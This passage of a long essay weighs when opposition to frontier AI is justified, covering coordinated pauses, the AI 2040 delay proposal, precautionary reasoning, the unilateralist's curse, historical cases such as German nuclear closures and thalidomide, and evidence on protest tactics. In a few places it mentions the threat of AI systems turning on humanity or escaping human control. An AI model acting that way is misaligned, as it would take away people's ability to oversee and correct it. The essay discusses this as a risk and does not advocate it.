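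The usual reply is that coordination solves the problem, since no developer catches up if they all slow down. Anthropic largely agrees, and expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A coordinated pause would require well-funded companies in several countries to stop on the same terms, with rules about what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company leads.

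A conditional promise doesn't require a company to act until the condition is met. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted by Outlook Business, said that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take. Outsiders can test his claim by watching whether the company helps meet the condition. Anthropic promised research on ways to verify a pause, and it could also let inspectors into its own data centres before its rivals do.

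In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a more detailed proposal called *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained the plan in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would buy time for safety research, make companies publish how they train their models, and let other companies and countries catch up. If the deal broke down, they would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the race did not resume with a larger stock of chips.

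The authors think verification is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Monitoring equipment might add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new centre. Anthropic is more pessimistic, saying that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. These views are compatible, because an inspector can easily find a large data centre but will find it harder to tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips can do both.

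A ten-year delay must reduce risk by more than a one-year delay to be justified. If superintelligence would prevent every death, a ten-year delay would result in about 620 million deaths, so it must cut the risk by at least 7.6 percentage points. Kokotajlo thinks that, under present conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on humanity, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. If both figures are treated as risks of extinction, the plan cuts the risk by at least 35 points, far more than required. If someone puts the present risk at 5%, no plan can cut it by more than five points, so she should reject the delay unless she expects superintelligence to prevent fewer than about two-thirds of deaths. She might well expect that, since the scenario allows AI as capable as top human experts by the mid-2030s, and many of the medical benefits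 could arrive before 2040.

The authors give their plan, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Axios' *First look* lists a gridlocked Congress and tension with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. That only partly weakens the argument about careless rivals, because a follower that copies the leader can still catch up and may then go ahead by itself. Protesters can reduce this danger by demanding that each company pause if the others do, as Stop the AI Race does.

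### Precaution against precaution

Some opponents would rather not calculate with unknown odds, so they appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a version from the 1998 Wingspread conference. Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and those who want to go ahead should bear the burden of proof.

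Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing". They forbid inaction, strict regulation and everything in between, because each carries some risk. They would also forbid a pause in AI development, since it could lead to deaths by delaying cures or let a careless developer take the lead.

Pessimism has the same problem. According to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, people may focus on the worst case because they can't assign sharp probabilities and so assume unfavourable ones, or because they give bad outcomes extra weight. Either attitude would make a person wary of launching superintelligence. But if they assume the launch will go badly, they should also assume their blockade will help the wrong company.

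The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save the principle by restricting it. As Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, explain, he borrowed from John Rawls's defence of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rawls knew that this is usually a poor rule, since anyone who followed it strictly would hardly leave the house. He thought it rational only in special circumstances. On Gardiner's account, people should avoid the worst outcome when four conditions hold:

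- They have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to an outcome that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic possibilities.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and estimates of its probability differ too widely to rely on. Whether it is a realistic threat is more controversial, though the July break-in makes loss of control harder to dismiss as fantasy. The condition about gains is the most difficult to meet. A healthy 30-year-old might be content without a much longer life, but a woman dying of motor neurone disease may want a cure more than anything else, and caution could mean she dies before there is one.

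If restricting AI means forgoing large benefits, the case for doing so doesn't fully meet Gardiner's conditions. A short pause in training more capable systems, with existing medical tools still in use, comes closer to meeting them than a permanent ban does.

Steigleder and colleagues doubt that the principle works even for climate change, which Gardiner regarded as a model case. Rawls imagined one person choosing between two clearly defined options, but climate policy has many decision-makers, nobody knows in detail how to run a world without fossil fuels, and the remedies may carry grave risks of their own. Strict rules in one country may also drive polluting industries to another, much as a pause in one country might move AI research abroad.

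Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers Sunstein by requiring precautions to be consistent and proportionate. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle doesn't forbid the precaution it recommends. Proportionality means matching the precaution to the threat and preferring the less costly of two adequate precautions.

Suppose an opponent adopts the rule that people must prevent anything that might realistically kill a million people. This rule forbids launching a superintelligence that nobody understands. But if AI might realistically prevent more than about one in 60 deaths worldwide, a one-year pause might lead to over a million deaths, so the rule forbids the pause too. She can avoid this conflict by applying the rule only to extinction. The rule then allows a pause unless the pause could itself lead to extinction, perhaps by letting a careless developer take the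 lead. That gives her a reason to want a pause that binds every serious developer. If compulsory inspections would reduce the risk as much as a pause, she should ask for inspections instead.

### When the most confident person decides

Suppose five groups are each considering the same drastic protest. The protest would do more harm than good, but each group, judging independently, has a 10% chance of thinking it would do more good than harm. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is 41%. With 20 groups, it would be 88%.

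*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist’s curse. It can arise even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased, because the person with the most optimistic view of the act decides for everyone. The idea comes from auctions, where the winner often pays too much. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that everyone else who might have wanted the item thought it was worth less.

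The groups' judgements are rarely independent. If all five learned about AI from the same few essays, they will tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance that at least one acts wrongly will be lower than 41%. Their agreement will also be weaker evidence that they are right.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, enough to eliminate the unilateralist's curse. They can begin by sharing their evidence. If they still disagree, each can imagine that everyone else in a position to act has decided against it, and ask whether the act still looks worthwhile. Or they can defer to a law, a vote, or their best guess about how a vote would go.

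Opponents of AI can protest without unanimous support, but they need to ask why others with the same fears have held back. Guido Reichstadter, for example, had reason to consider Pause AI's ban on direct action before helping to found Stop AI. How much weight the ban deserved depends on the group's reasons. It was much more relevant to his plans if Pause AI thought blockades would fail than if it wanted to avoid lawsuits.

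The same reasoning applies to companies that decide alone to launch. If five companies could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance of at least one release is again 41%. The most optimistic company then sets the risk for everyone, and the prospect of profit makes optimism more likely. Requiring government approval may only recreate the problem among countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the technology is the most likely to permit it.

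A poll of the companies wouldn't solve this either. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judge a project harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means is skewed towards going ahead. Researchers who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build don't usually start companies to build it. There is a case for giving a vote to everyone the project would affect.

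The unilateralist's curse also applies to "spoilers", people who can single-handedly block something worthwhile. An opponent with that power has the same reason for restraint as a company, but few opponents have that power. A mistaken company can also do far more harm than a mistaken protester, because a system that escapes human control may be impossible to recall, while protesters can call off an afternoon's blockade.

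Scientists have sometimes managed to wait for one another. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference the following February, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines.

One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history may not support their principle. Bostrom's group gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably disapproved. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that many people outside the government might have voted for the leak.

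The second reply is better, and it separates Ellsberg from most protesters. He gave the public information it needed to judge for itself. An employee who reveals that an AI company hid a failed safety test does the same, and so has a stronger claim to act alone than someone who blocks the company's entrance, which gives the public no new information about the risk.

### When equally informed people disagree

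Besides the unilateralist's curse, which is a problem about how to act, disagreement raises a problem about what to believe. In a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become less confident and check the sum. Some philosophers think the same applies to any disagreement between equally informed and capable people. Others hold that someone who has reasoned correctly may stand by her answer, but the person who made the mistake also thinks he reasoned correctly.

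The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities can't disagree if each knows the other's conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues caution that real people rarely meet these conditions. They start from different assumptions, and they may not report their views honestly. In a dispute about AI, one person may think of it as a new weapon and another as a new kind of medicine, and more data won't necessarily lead them to agree.

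Disagreement should still change both sides' estimates. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of extinction at 20% and an equally qualified colleague puts it at 0.2%. An outsider who trusts them equally should estimate the risk at about 10%. Even if she thinks the optimist is nine times as likely to be right, her estimate should be about 2%. A company therefore can't treat the risk as negligible just because experts disagree. An opponent of deployment can't ignore disagreement about her methods either. If she thinks a blockade would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and an equally informed ally thinks it would raise the risk by the same amount, she should expect it to leave the risk unchanged on average.

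Judging who is equally informed is often hard. An engineer at an AI company may know more about its systems than any critic, but he has a salary to protect, and the colleagues who feared the technology most may have left. The critic has loyalties too. Neither should judge the other incompetent just for disagreeing, since anyone could dismiss every opponent that way. Instead, they can compare track records or ask each other for the evidence behind their estimates.

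People can take disagreement seriously and still voice their own view. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people can "comply in action, defy in thought". An opponent can keep saying that AI is likely to kill everyone while declining to impose losses on others that only she thinks worthwhile. If she kept her doubts to herself, the others would lose evidence they need.

She and her critics can also look for measures that make sense on both views. The two researchers would probably disagree about a ten-year delay, but both could support inspections of the largest training runs. Inspections would cost little whichever estimate is right, and they might bring the two estimates closer together.

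## What has opposition to new technology achieved, and at what cost?

People who oppose AI today can only guess what their protests will prevent and what they will delay. Opponents of earlier technologies had to guess too, but researchers have since tried to measure the gains and losses from their opposition. The data are best for nuclear power, because its opponents won in some countries.

### Nuclear power and its replacements

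In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had supplied the electricity that the world's nuclear reactors produced from 1971 to 2009. They assumed that coal would have replaced the reactors that ran most steadily and gas the rest, a mix of about 95% coal worldwide. They then multiplied the output by each source's average death rate from accidents and pollution, which was about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) for coal, 3 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. They estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900.

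The fossil-fuel death rates could be four times too high or too low, but the choice of replacement matters more, because the number of deaths prevented would be about a tenth as large if gas had replaced all the reactors. Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”*, argued that saving energy and building renewables could do more in the near term, and that nuclear power saves lives only at high cost and with a greater risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”*, replied that wind and sunshine vary too much to replace plants that run around the clock, and noted that France had raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from 8.5% to over 70% in ten years.

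Kharecha and Hansen have the better case about the past. Even between 2000 and 2009, renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2% of the world's electricity, so a country that gave up a reactor in 1980 would probably have burned coal. Their critics have a stronger case about the future, since Kharecha and Hansen themselves describe their projections to 2050 as upper limits because renewables could supply much of the electricity that cancelled reactors would have generated.

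The 1.84 million figure is an estimate of the deaths prevented by reactors that companies built despite the opposition, not of the deaths caused by the anti-nuclear movement. To work out how much harm the movement did, one would need to know which reactors it stopped and which the builders would have abandoned anyway because they were too expensive. Germany is a better test, because opponents there got working reactors closed.

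*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) traces the closure of Germany's nuclear reactors to protests in the 1970s. A government that included the Green Party agreed to phase out nuclear power around 2000, and Angela Merkel's government later postponed the closures. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 Germans protested. By May, the government had decided to close eight of the country's 17 reactors immediately and the rest by 2022.

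The three economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power stations, then used it to predict what each station would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that this held through 2019, even after the team allowed for faster investment in renewables. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), the published version of the study, puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

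Their 2020 draft gave a higher figure, $12 billion. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) explains that the draft attributed 1,100 extra deaths a year to the pollution and valued each life at $7.9 million. The final estimate is lower, so 1,100 may be too high. The same commentary puts the benefits of closure, such as fewer accidents and less waste, at under $200 million a year. That figure is uncertain because it depends on the probability of an event with very few precedents, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the result. If a severe accident cost €300 billion, the closures would have to prevent one every century to be worth even €3 billion a year. No commercial reactor in western Europe has had an accident on that scale.

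Estimates of this kind vary in quality. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts total avoidable deaths at 5,800. Another researcher examined what would have happened if Germany had invested in new reactors instead of renewables. In *Critical response to the scientific article*, Fraunhofer ISI called his method "fundamentally flawed" and suspected that he had overstated the wind investment of 2002 about fourfold. The case against the phase-out is strongest when limited to reactors that already existed.

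The campaign against the four large companies that owned the reactors mostly harmed third parties. The companies suffered little, because they also owned coal-fired stations that now ran for longer. Households paid more for electricity, and people who lived near the coal stations breathed dirtier air. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people remember Chernobyl but can't trace a neighbour's death to a particular power station.

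Many campaigners had wanted wind and solar power to replace the reactors, and the government could have closed coal stations first, so politicians share the blame. But anyone could have looked up in 2011 which power stations had spare capacity, and opponents who demand the withdrawal of a product ought to find out what people will use instead.

Japan's reactor closures caused deaths in a different way. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuel and raised their prices, so people heated their homes less. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts, and estimated that the higher prices led to about 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of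 their work, compares this with the accident's toll of about 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

The deaths counted in the cities fall slightly short of the 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The national figure would be higher, at about 4,600, but only if the rest of Japan resembled the cities. The comparison also depends on treating the evacuation as part of the accident. If officials moved frail patients who would have been safer in their beds, some of those 1,232 people died of excessive caution too. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found additional deaths in summer. The government had urged people to save electricity, many used less air conditioning, and more of them died on very hot days.

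### A crop that was not ready

Scientists modified Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Environmental groups have fought the crop since researchers announced it in 2000, and critics of these groups often accuse them of letting children die.

In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman tried to measure the harm caused by India's delay in approving Golden Rice. The rice's health benefits appeared to be far greater than its costs, so they inferred that the government must have perceived some other cost. They modeled approval as a decision that is hard to reverse and may be worth postponing until more information arrives. In their model, the perceived cost had to be at least $199 million a year to explain a decade's delay. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's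 power, and estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life because of the delay.

The estimate assumes that the government could have approved a usable crop early in that decade. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed this in 2016. They argued that the rice was still not ready for farmers because it had yielded poorly in Philippine trials, not because of activists. Protesters wrecked one trial plot in 2013, but there were other plots. The first version of the rice also contained too little beta-carotene to be much use, and its developers did not announce a much better one until 2005. They then had to breed the trait into varieties that farmers would want to plant.

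Supporters of Golden Rice reply that strict rules on modified plants, which campaigners helped to bring about, also slowed the breeding. That is plausible, but then opposition is responsible only for the delay those rules added, which can't be worked out from the 1.4 million figure. The case against opponents is stronger for recent years. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, and a court there stopped it in 2024 after farmers' groups and Greenpeace petitioned against it. If the seed was good and families would have eaten the rice, children have gone without vitamin A because of that case.

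A campaign can delay a product only from the day the product would otherwise have been ready. People therefore make the same mistake when they blame opponents of AI for delaying a cure that no laboratory has found.

### The drug that an official held back

In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration. The law then allowed the company to start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was weak and kept sending the application back. After a British doctor reported nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months, she asked the company to show that thalidomide would not harm a foetus.

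In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. More than 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. About 17 were born in the United States, and those cases occurred because the company had already given samples to doctors there.

When Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, she knew that the company had not answered her questions and that Americans who couldn't sleep had other pills. She did not know that the drug deformed babies. Her refusal would have been justified even if it had turned out to be harmless, because patients would have lost little by waiting. She had good grounds for distrust, but unlike someone blockading the company's factory, she also had a duty to judge the evidence and the legal power to say no.

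In 1962, Congress responded to the thalidomide scandal by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and had cost patients more than it saved them. Others dispute his estimate, partly because the flow of new drugs was already slowing before the law passed. Either way, the success of refusing to approve thalidomide does not show that every rule it inspired was worthwhile.

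### What the Luddites lost

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Most did not object to machinery itself. In Nottinghamshire, stocking-makers had worked on knitting frames for generations, and they smashed the frames of employers who cut pay or turned out shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woollen cloth by hand faced machines that needed far fewer workers to do the same job.

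Opponents of the machines were right about their own prospects. The earnings of handloom weavers in Lancashire fell by more than half in the early decades of the nineteenth century. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages grew much faster after that, but a weaver who was 30 in 1811 would have been nearly 60 by then, if he was still alive. The weavers' great-grandchildren were far richer than they could have been without the machines.

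The Luddites' campaign achieved little. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a while, but the machines still spread. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent thousands of soldiers, and after Luddites in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner, the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

If the Luddites had stopped mechanised textile production everywhere, later generations would have been much worse off. That harm counts against a ban, but it doesn't justify letting the weavers starve for later generations' benefit. Pensions or a tax on the new mills could have met the weavers' complaint while keeping the machines. A copywriter who loses his job to a chatbot is in a similar position. His loss is a strong reason to compensate him, but a weaker reason to deprive everyone else of the chatbot.

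### Why famous cases mislead

It is easy to list foolish objections to technology and almost as easy to list ignored warnings. Warnings that were heeded are harder to recognize because the harm didn't happen. People remember thalidomide because other countries sold it and thousands of children were born with damaged limbs. If every country had refused it, Frances Kelsey, who held up its approval in the United States, would have been an obscure official who delayed a sleeping pill.

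Suppose regulators refuse 100 products, ten of which would have been disastrous. If no other country sells them, nobody learns which ten, and all 100 refusals look like needless caution. When regulators approve a disastrous product, its victims can be counted. Historians who judge refusal by its visible results will therefore miss many of the disasters it prevented. They will also miss many of the harms it caused, because no register lists the patients who died for lack of a drug that nobody developed.

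The people who compile the cases also have views about regulation. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 risks that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and agreed about only four. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. This is a useful correction to stories about unfounded fears, but an environmental protection agency was unlikely to publish a list of warnings that proved false. Neither the critics' list nor the report's count gives the probability that the next warning is correct.

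Nuclear power and Golden Rice differ from AI in different ways. A reactor can contaminate a region, but it can't copy itself or help to design its successor. Coal and nuclear plants both supply electricity, so economists can calculate the effects of replacing one with the other. No one can do that for a superintelligence that might cure ageing or kill everyone. Golden Rice has a single purpose, and its developers meant to give it away to poor farmers, so its opponents faced nothing like the AI companies' profits or a race between great powers.

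Kelsey could refuse one drug for one use without affecting the rest of medicine. Frontier AI is harder to restrict selectively, because the same model may summarise medical records and write software for breaking into computers. Her refusal also did not make the United States lose any advantage over other countries, whereas a country that holds back AI may worry about falling behind. The Luddites lost their livelihoods to machines that worked as their owners intended, and they had no reason to fear, as some people do with AI, that the machines would escape human control.

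Some of these differences favour the opponents of AI and others count against them. Caution is more valuable than it was with stocking frames because AI could cause an irreversible disaster, but AI also has many more uses, so refusing it can deprive people of far more.

### Do disruptive protests win people over?

Opponents who are right about a technology can still choose tactics that fail. In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on what they call the activist's dilemma. Participants read about protesters who either behaved moderately or harmed or greatly inconvenienced other people, for example by blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its members used the more extreme tactics. In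 five, they also became less favourable to the cause itself.

This is called a dilemma because extreme tactics also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. A polite vigil offends nobody but may not make the news. The experiments could not measure these benefits of extreme tactics because every participant had to read about the protest.

A radical group may also help its more moderate allies. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. People supported a moderate faction more when they also read about a radical one than when they read about the moderates alone or alongside other moderates. The effect came from the radicals' tactics, not the extremity of their demands. The moderates seemed less radical when compared with people who destroyed property.

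The two sets of results are compatible, because a radical group can damage its own reputation while improving that of a more moderate group. If this applies to AI, a blockade by Stop AI might win sympathy for Pause AI, which does not allow blockades. But that would only happen if the public can tell the two groups apart, and many people won't because the names are so similar.

In November 2022, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and halted traffic over several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results of a survey in which the polling company YouGov questioned 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have warmed to Friends of the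 Earth.

That rise is small, and the protest may not have caused all of it. The annual United Nations climate conference opened the same week, and there was no comparable group of Britons who had heard about the conference but not the motorway protest. The survey does suggest that the protest did not turn the public against moderate campaigners, but it did not measure whether the government cut oil production.

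Violent protest appears to do worse than peaceful protest. Hastings (2022), a veteran American activist who teaches conflict resolution, cites research by the political scientist Omar Wasow, who found that peaceful Black protests in the 1960s moved nearby voters slightly towards politicians who supported civil rights, while violent ones moved voters towards candidates who promised law and order. Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of the riots from other influences, and estimated that violent protests in 1968 shifted between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans. Hastings also describes a Stanford University experiment in which 800 people read invented news reports. Reports of violence by anti-racist protesters made readers less favourable to the protesters' side, which benefited the white nationalists they opposed.

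Hastings also describes a campaign he took part in, which shows how hard it is for participants to tell what worked. In 2006, he and others repeatedly occupied the office of Gordon Smith, a senator from Oregon, to get him to vote against further funding for the Iraq war. Smith lost his seat to an opponent of the war in 2008, and Hastings admits that nobody can know how much the sit-ins contributed. But that election came two years after the sit-ins and a few weeks into a financial crisis, and Smith's party did badly almost everywhere.

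None of these studies concerned AI. People have long held views on animal rights and abortion, often tied to a political party, whereas many are still making up their minds about AI and use it every day. A blockade might therefore change more minds about AI than about an older issue, in either direction.

### When AI's opponents have won

Direct evidence about opposition to AI comes from case histories. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) looked for disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or public body. They found 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and by adding cases from press reports and two earlier academic studies. They narrowed these to 43 by excluding manifestos and general online complaints, and by no longer adding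 cases once new ones stopped revealing new patterns.

That method is good for finding out what kinds of things happen, but not how often. Newspapers rarely report quiet defeats or quiet victories, such as a manager dropping a tool after one complaint, so dividing the successes by 43 does not give a success rate.

Opponents have won some disputes within a year. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades, then went back to teachers' assessments after students protested. Stanford University withdrew an algorithm that had decided which staff would get COVID-19 vaccines first. An American eating-disorder charity, NEDA, shut down a chatbot that had given harmful advice. In each case, the harm was obvious, everyone knew who had caused it, and the institution could easily go back to doing without the algorithm.

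Other victories took years and changed the law. After five years of pressure from campaigners, Germany's constitutional court struck down the legal basis for police data-analysis software in the state of Hesse. Survivors of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) campaigned with public-interest groups for the Take It Down Act, an American law that makes publishing such images a crime. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books won compensation and the destruction of the pirated files.

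Targets usually fought back. Pi and colleagues sort their responses into six kinds:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, accused of discrimination by its hiring software, said that employers made the decisions |
| Denying or playing down harm | An executive at the eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing her complaint |
| Restricting complaints | Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
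| Defending the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the British grading system "robust" |
| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding slowly or in part | Arkansas restored payments to some people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but resisted an audit |

Courts rejected Workday's and Clearview's defences, and the charity had to back down once others confirmed the complaint. But even a weak defence uses up the other side's time and money. When Idaho refused to reveal its formula, the people whose budgets it had cut argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the decision. They won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace the formula, but in 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully complied.

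Opponents can also win a dispute without stopping the activity they object to. Employees' protests led Google to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, but the military carried on with other contractors. Google's later contract with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus, bars it from withdrawing its services, so staff protests had no comparable effect. European regulators have fined Clearview repeatedly, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no offices or seizable assets in Europe.

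Pi and colleagues conclude that a strong coalition can't make up for the lack of a court or regulator with power over the target. They also think opponents do badly when the harm lies in the future and the demand threatens the target's main business. One of their examples is the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It attracted enormous publicity, but no major company paused. These explanations are only hypotheses, because the researchers knew how each dispute had ended when they looked for its causes. Still, the explanations fit the nuclear case fairly well. Germany's reactors had enforceable licences, one government could close them all, and the owners had coal stations to fall back on.

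The demand to stop frontier AI meets most of the conditions that Pi and colleagues associate with failure. They suggest that opponents in such cases may get further by first gathering evidence and winning procedural safeguards, for example through coordinated requests for government records.

### What chance of success may an opponent assume?

A nurse who wants her hospital to withdraw one triage tool may reasonably assume she has a fair chance of success if she can document its mistakes, the hospital can go back to ranking patients by hand, and a union or regulator will take up the case. She shouldn't put a percentage on it, because the published cases overrepresent disputes that made the news. Someone who wants every leading company to stop training larger models should assume that the chance is low and that any single protest will hardly change it.

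She may answer that a low chance of success is enough when the stakes are so high. Suppose her protest has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pause, and the pause would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Ignoring any losses from delay, the protest would save an expected 82 lives. This reasoning would seem to justify almost any action that killed fewer people than that.

When a protest has only a one-in-a-million chance of helping, nobody can tell whether it is more likely to help or to do harm. It might alienate a wavering legislator or discredit a better campaign, and the experiments on extreme tactics show that such a backlash is a real risk. If the chances of helping and harming are equal and the stakes are the same, the expected benefit is zero. That is a good reason to treat prospect of success as a separate condition instead of just a factor in calculating expected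 benefit. An opponent needs evidence strong enough to show that her action is more likely to help than to hurt.

Applying this test to each marcher alone would be unfair. The 250,000 Germans who demonstrated in 2011 probably changed the policy together, although no single marcher did. The right test for a participant is whether the campaign as a whole has a reasonable chance of success, and whether her part in it imposes more on others than it contributes.

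The German campaign also took about 40 years, and it won when an accident abroad changed what politicians thought they could defend. If the chance of a comparable shock in AI were 5% a year, the chance of at least one within a decade would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. An opponent can't know the real figure, but if success usually depends on such shocks, she has more reason to build an organisation that will still exist when one comes than to risk everything on a single dramatic act this year. She also has time to work out what to ask for, which matters because Germany's opponents of nuclear power got the closures they had demanded for decades in 2011, but the coal stations stayed open.

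## When are boycotts, refusals and other lawful pressure justified?

When Germany closed its reactors, much of the harm fell on people who lived near coal stations. Most lawful opposition to AI does far less harm to other people. A customer who cancels a chatbot subscription withholds only future payments, to which the company had no claim. A campaign against a data centre, however, can deprive a town of jobs and tax revenue that some residents wanted. Both actions are legal, but the campaign needs much stronger justification.

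### Refusing to use AI

Someone who gives up AI may hope to weaken AI companies, or may only want no part in what they do. One person leaving won't weaken them, since a $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, and a user who pays nothing may save the company money by leaving.

A customer may want no part in an AI company's project even if her refusal has no effect on it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in 2000 that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong share responsibility for it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. He discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, when so many aircraft took part that one crew's bombs hardly changed the outcome. An engineer who trains frontier models takes part in the companies' project in much the same way. A customer is less involved, because she can use the product without sharing the aim of building a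 more powerful one. If she believes the company is endangering everyone, she has a good reason to stop paying it, but a neighbour who shares her belief and still asks a chatbot for recipes has done little wrong.

Refusal is harder to defend when somebody else bears the consequences. A charity worker may dislike AI translation, but if a refugee needs a doctor at night and nobody in the building speaks his language, she should use it.

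Abstainers may also do more good by talking about their concerns than by abstaining, since few people learn of a quietly cancelled subscription. According to 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. The article therefore recommends talking candidly about these concerns with friends, family and colleagues.

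### Resigning from AI work

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he declines, the laboratory will hire a keener man who will push the research further. On a simple calculation of consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because it treats his deepest convictions as one more preference, to be set aside whenever someone else is willing to do what he abhors.

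People who quit AI companies face the same objection, that conscientious people will leave the field to others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses a version of it to explain why his company exists. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe.

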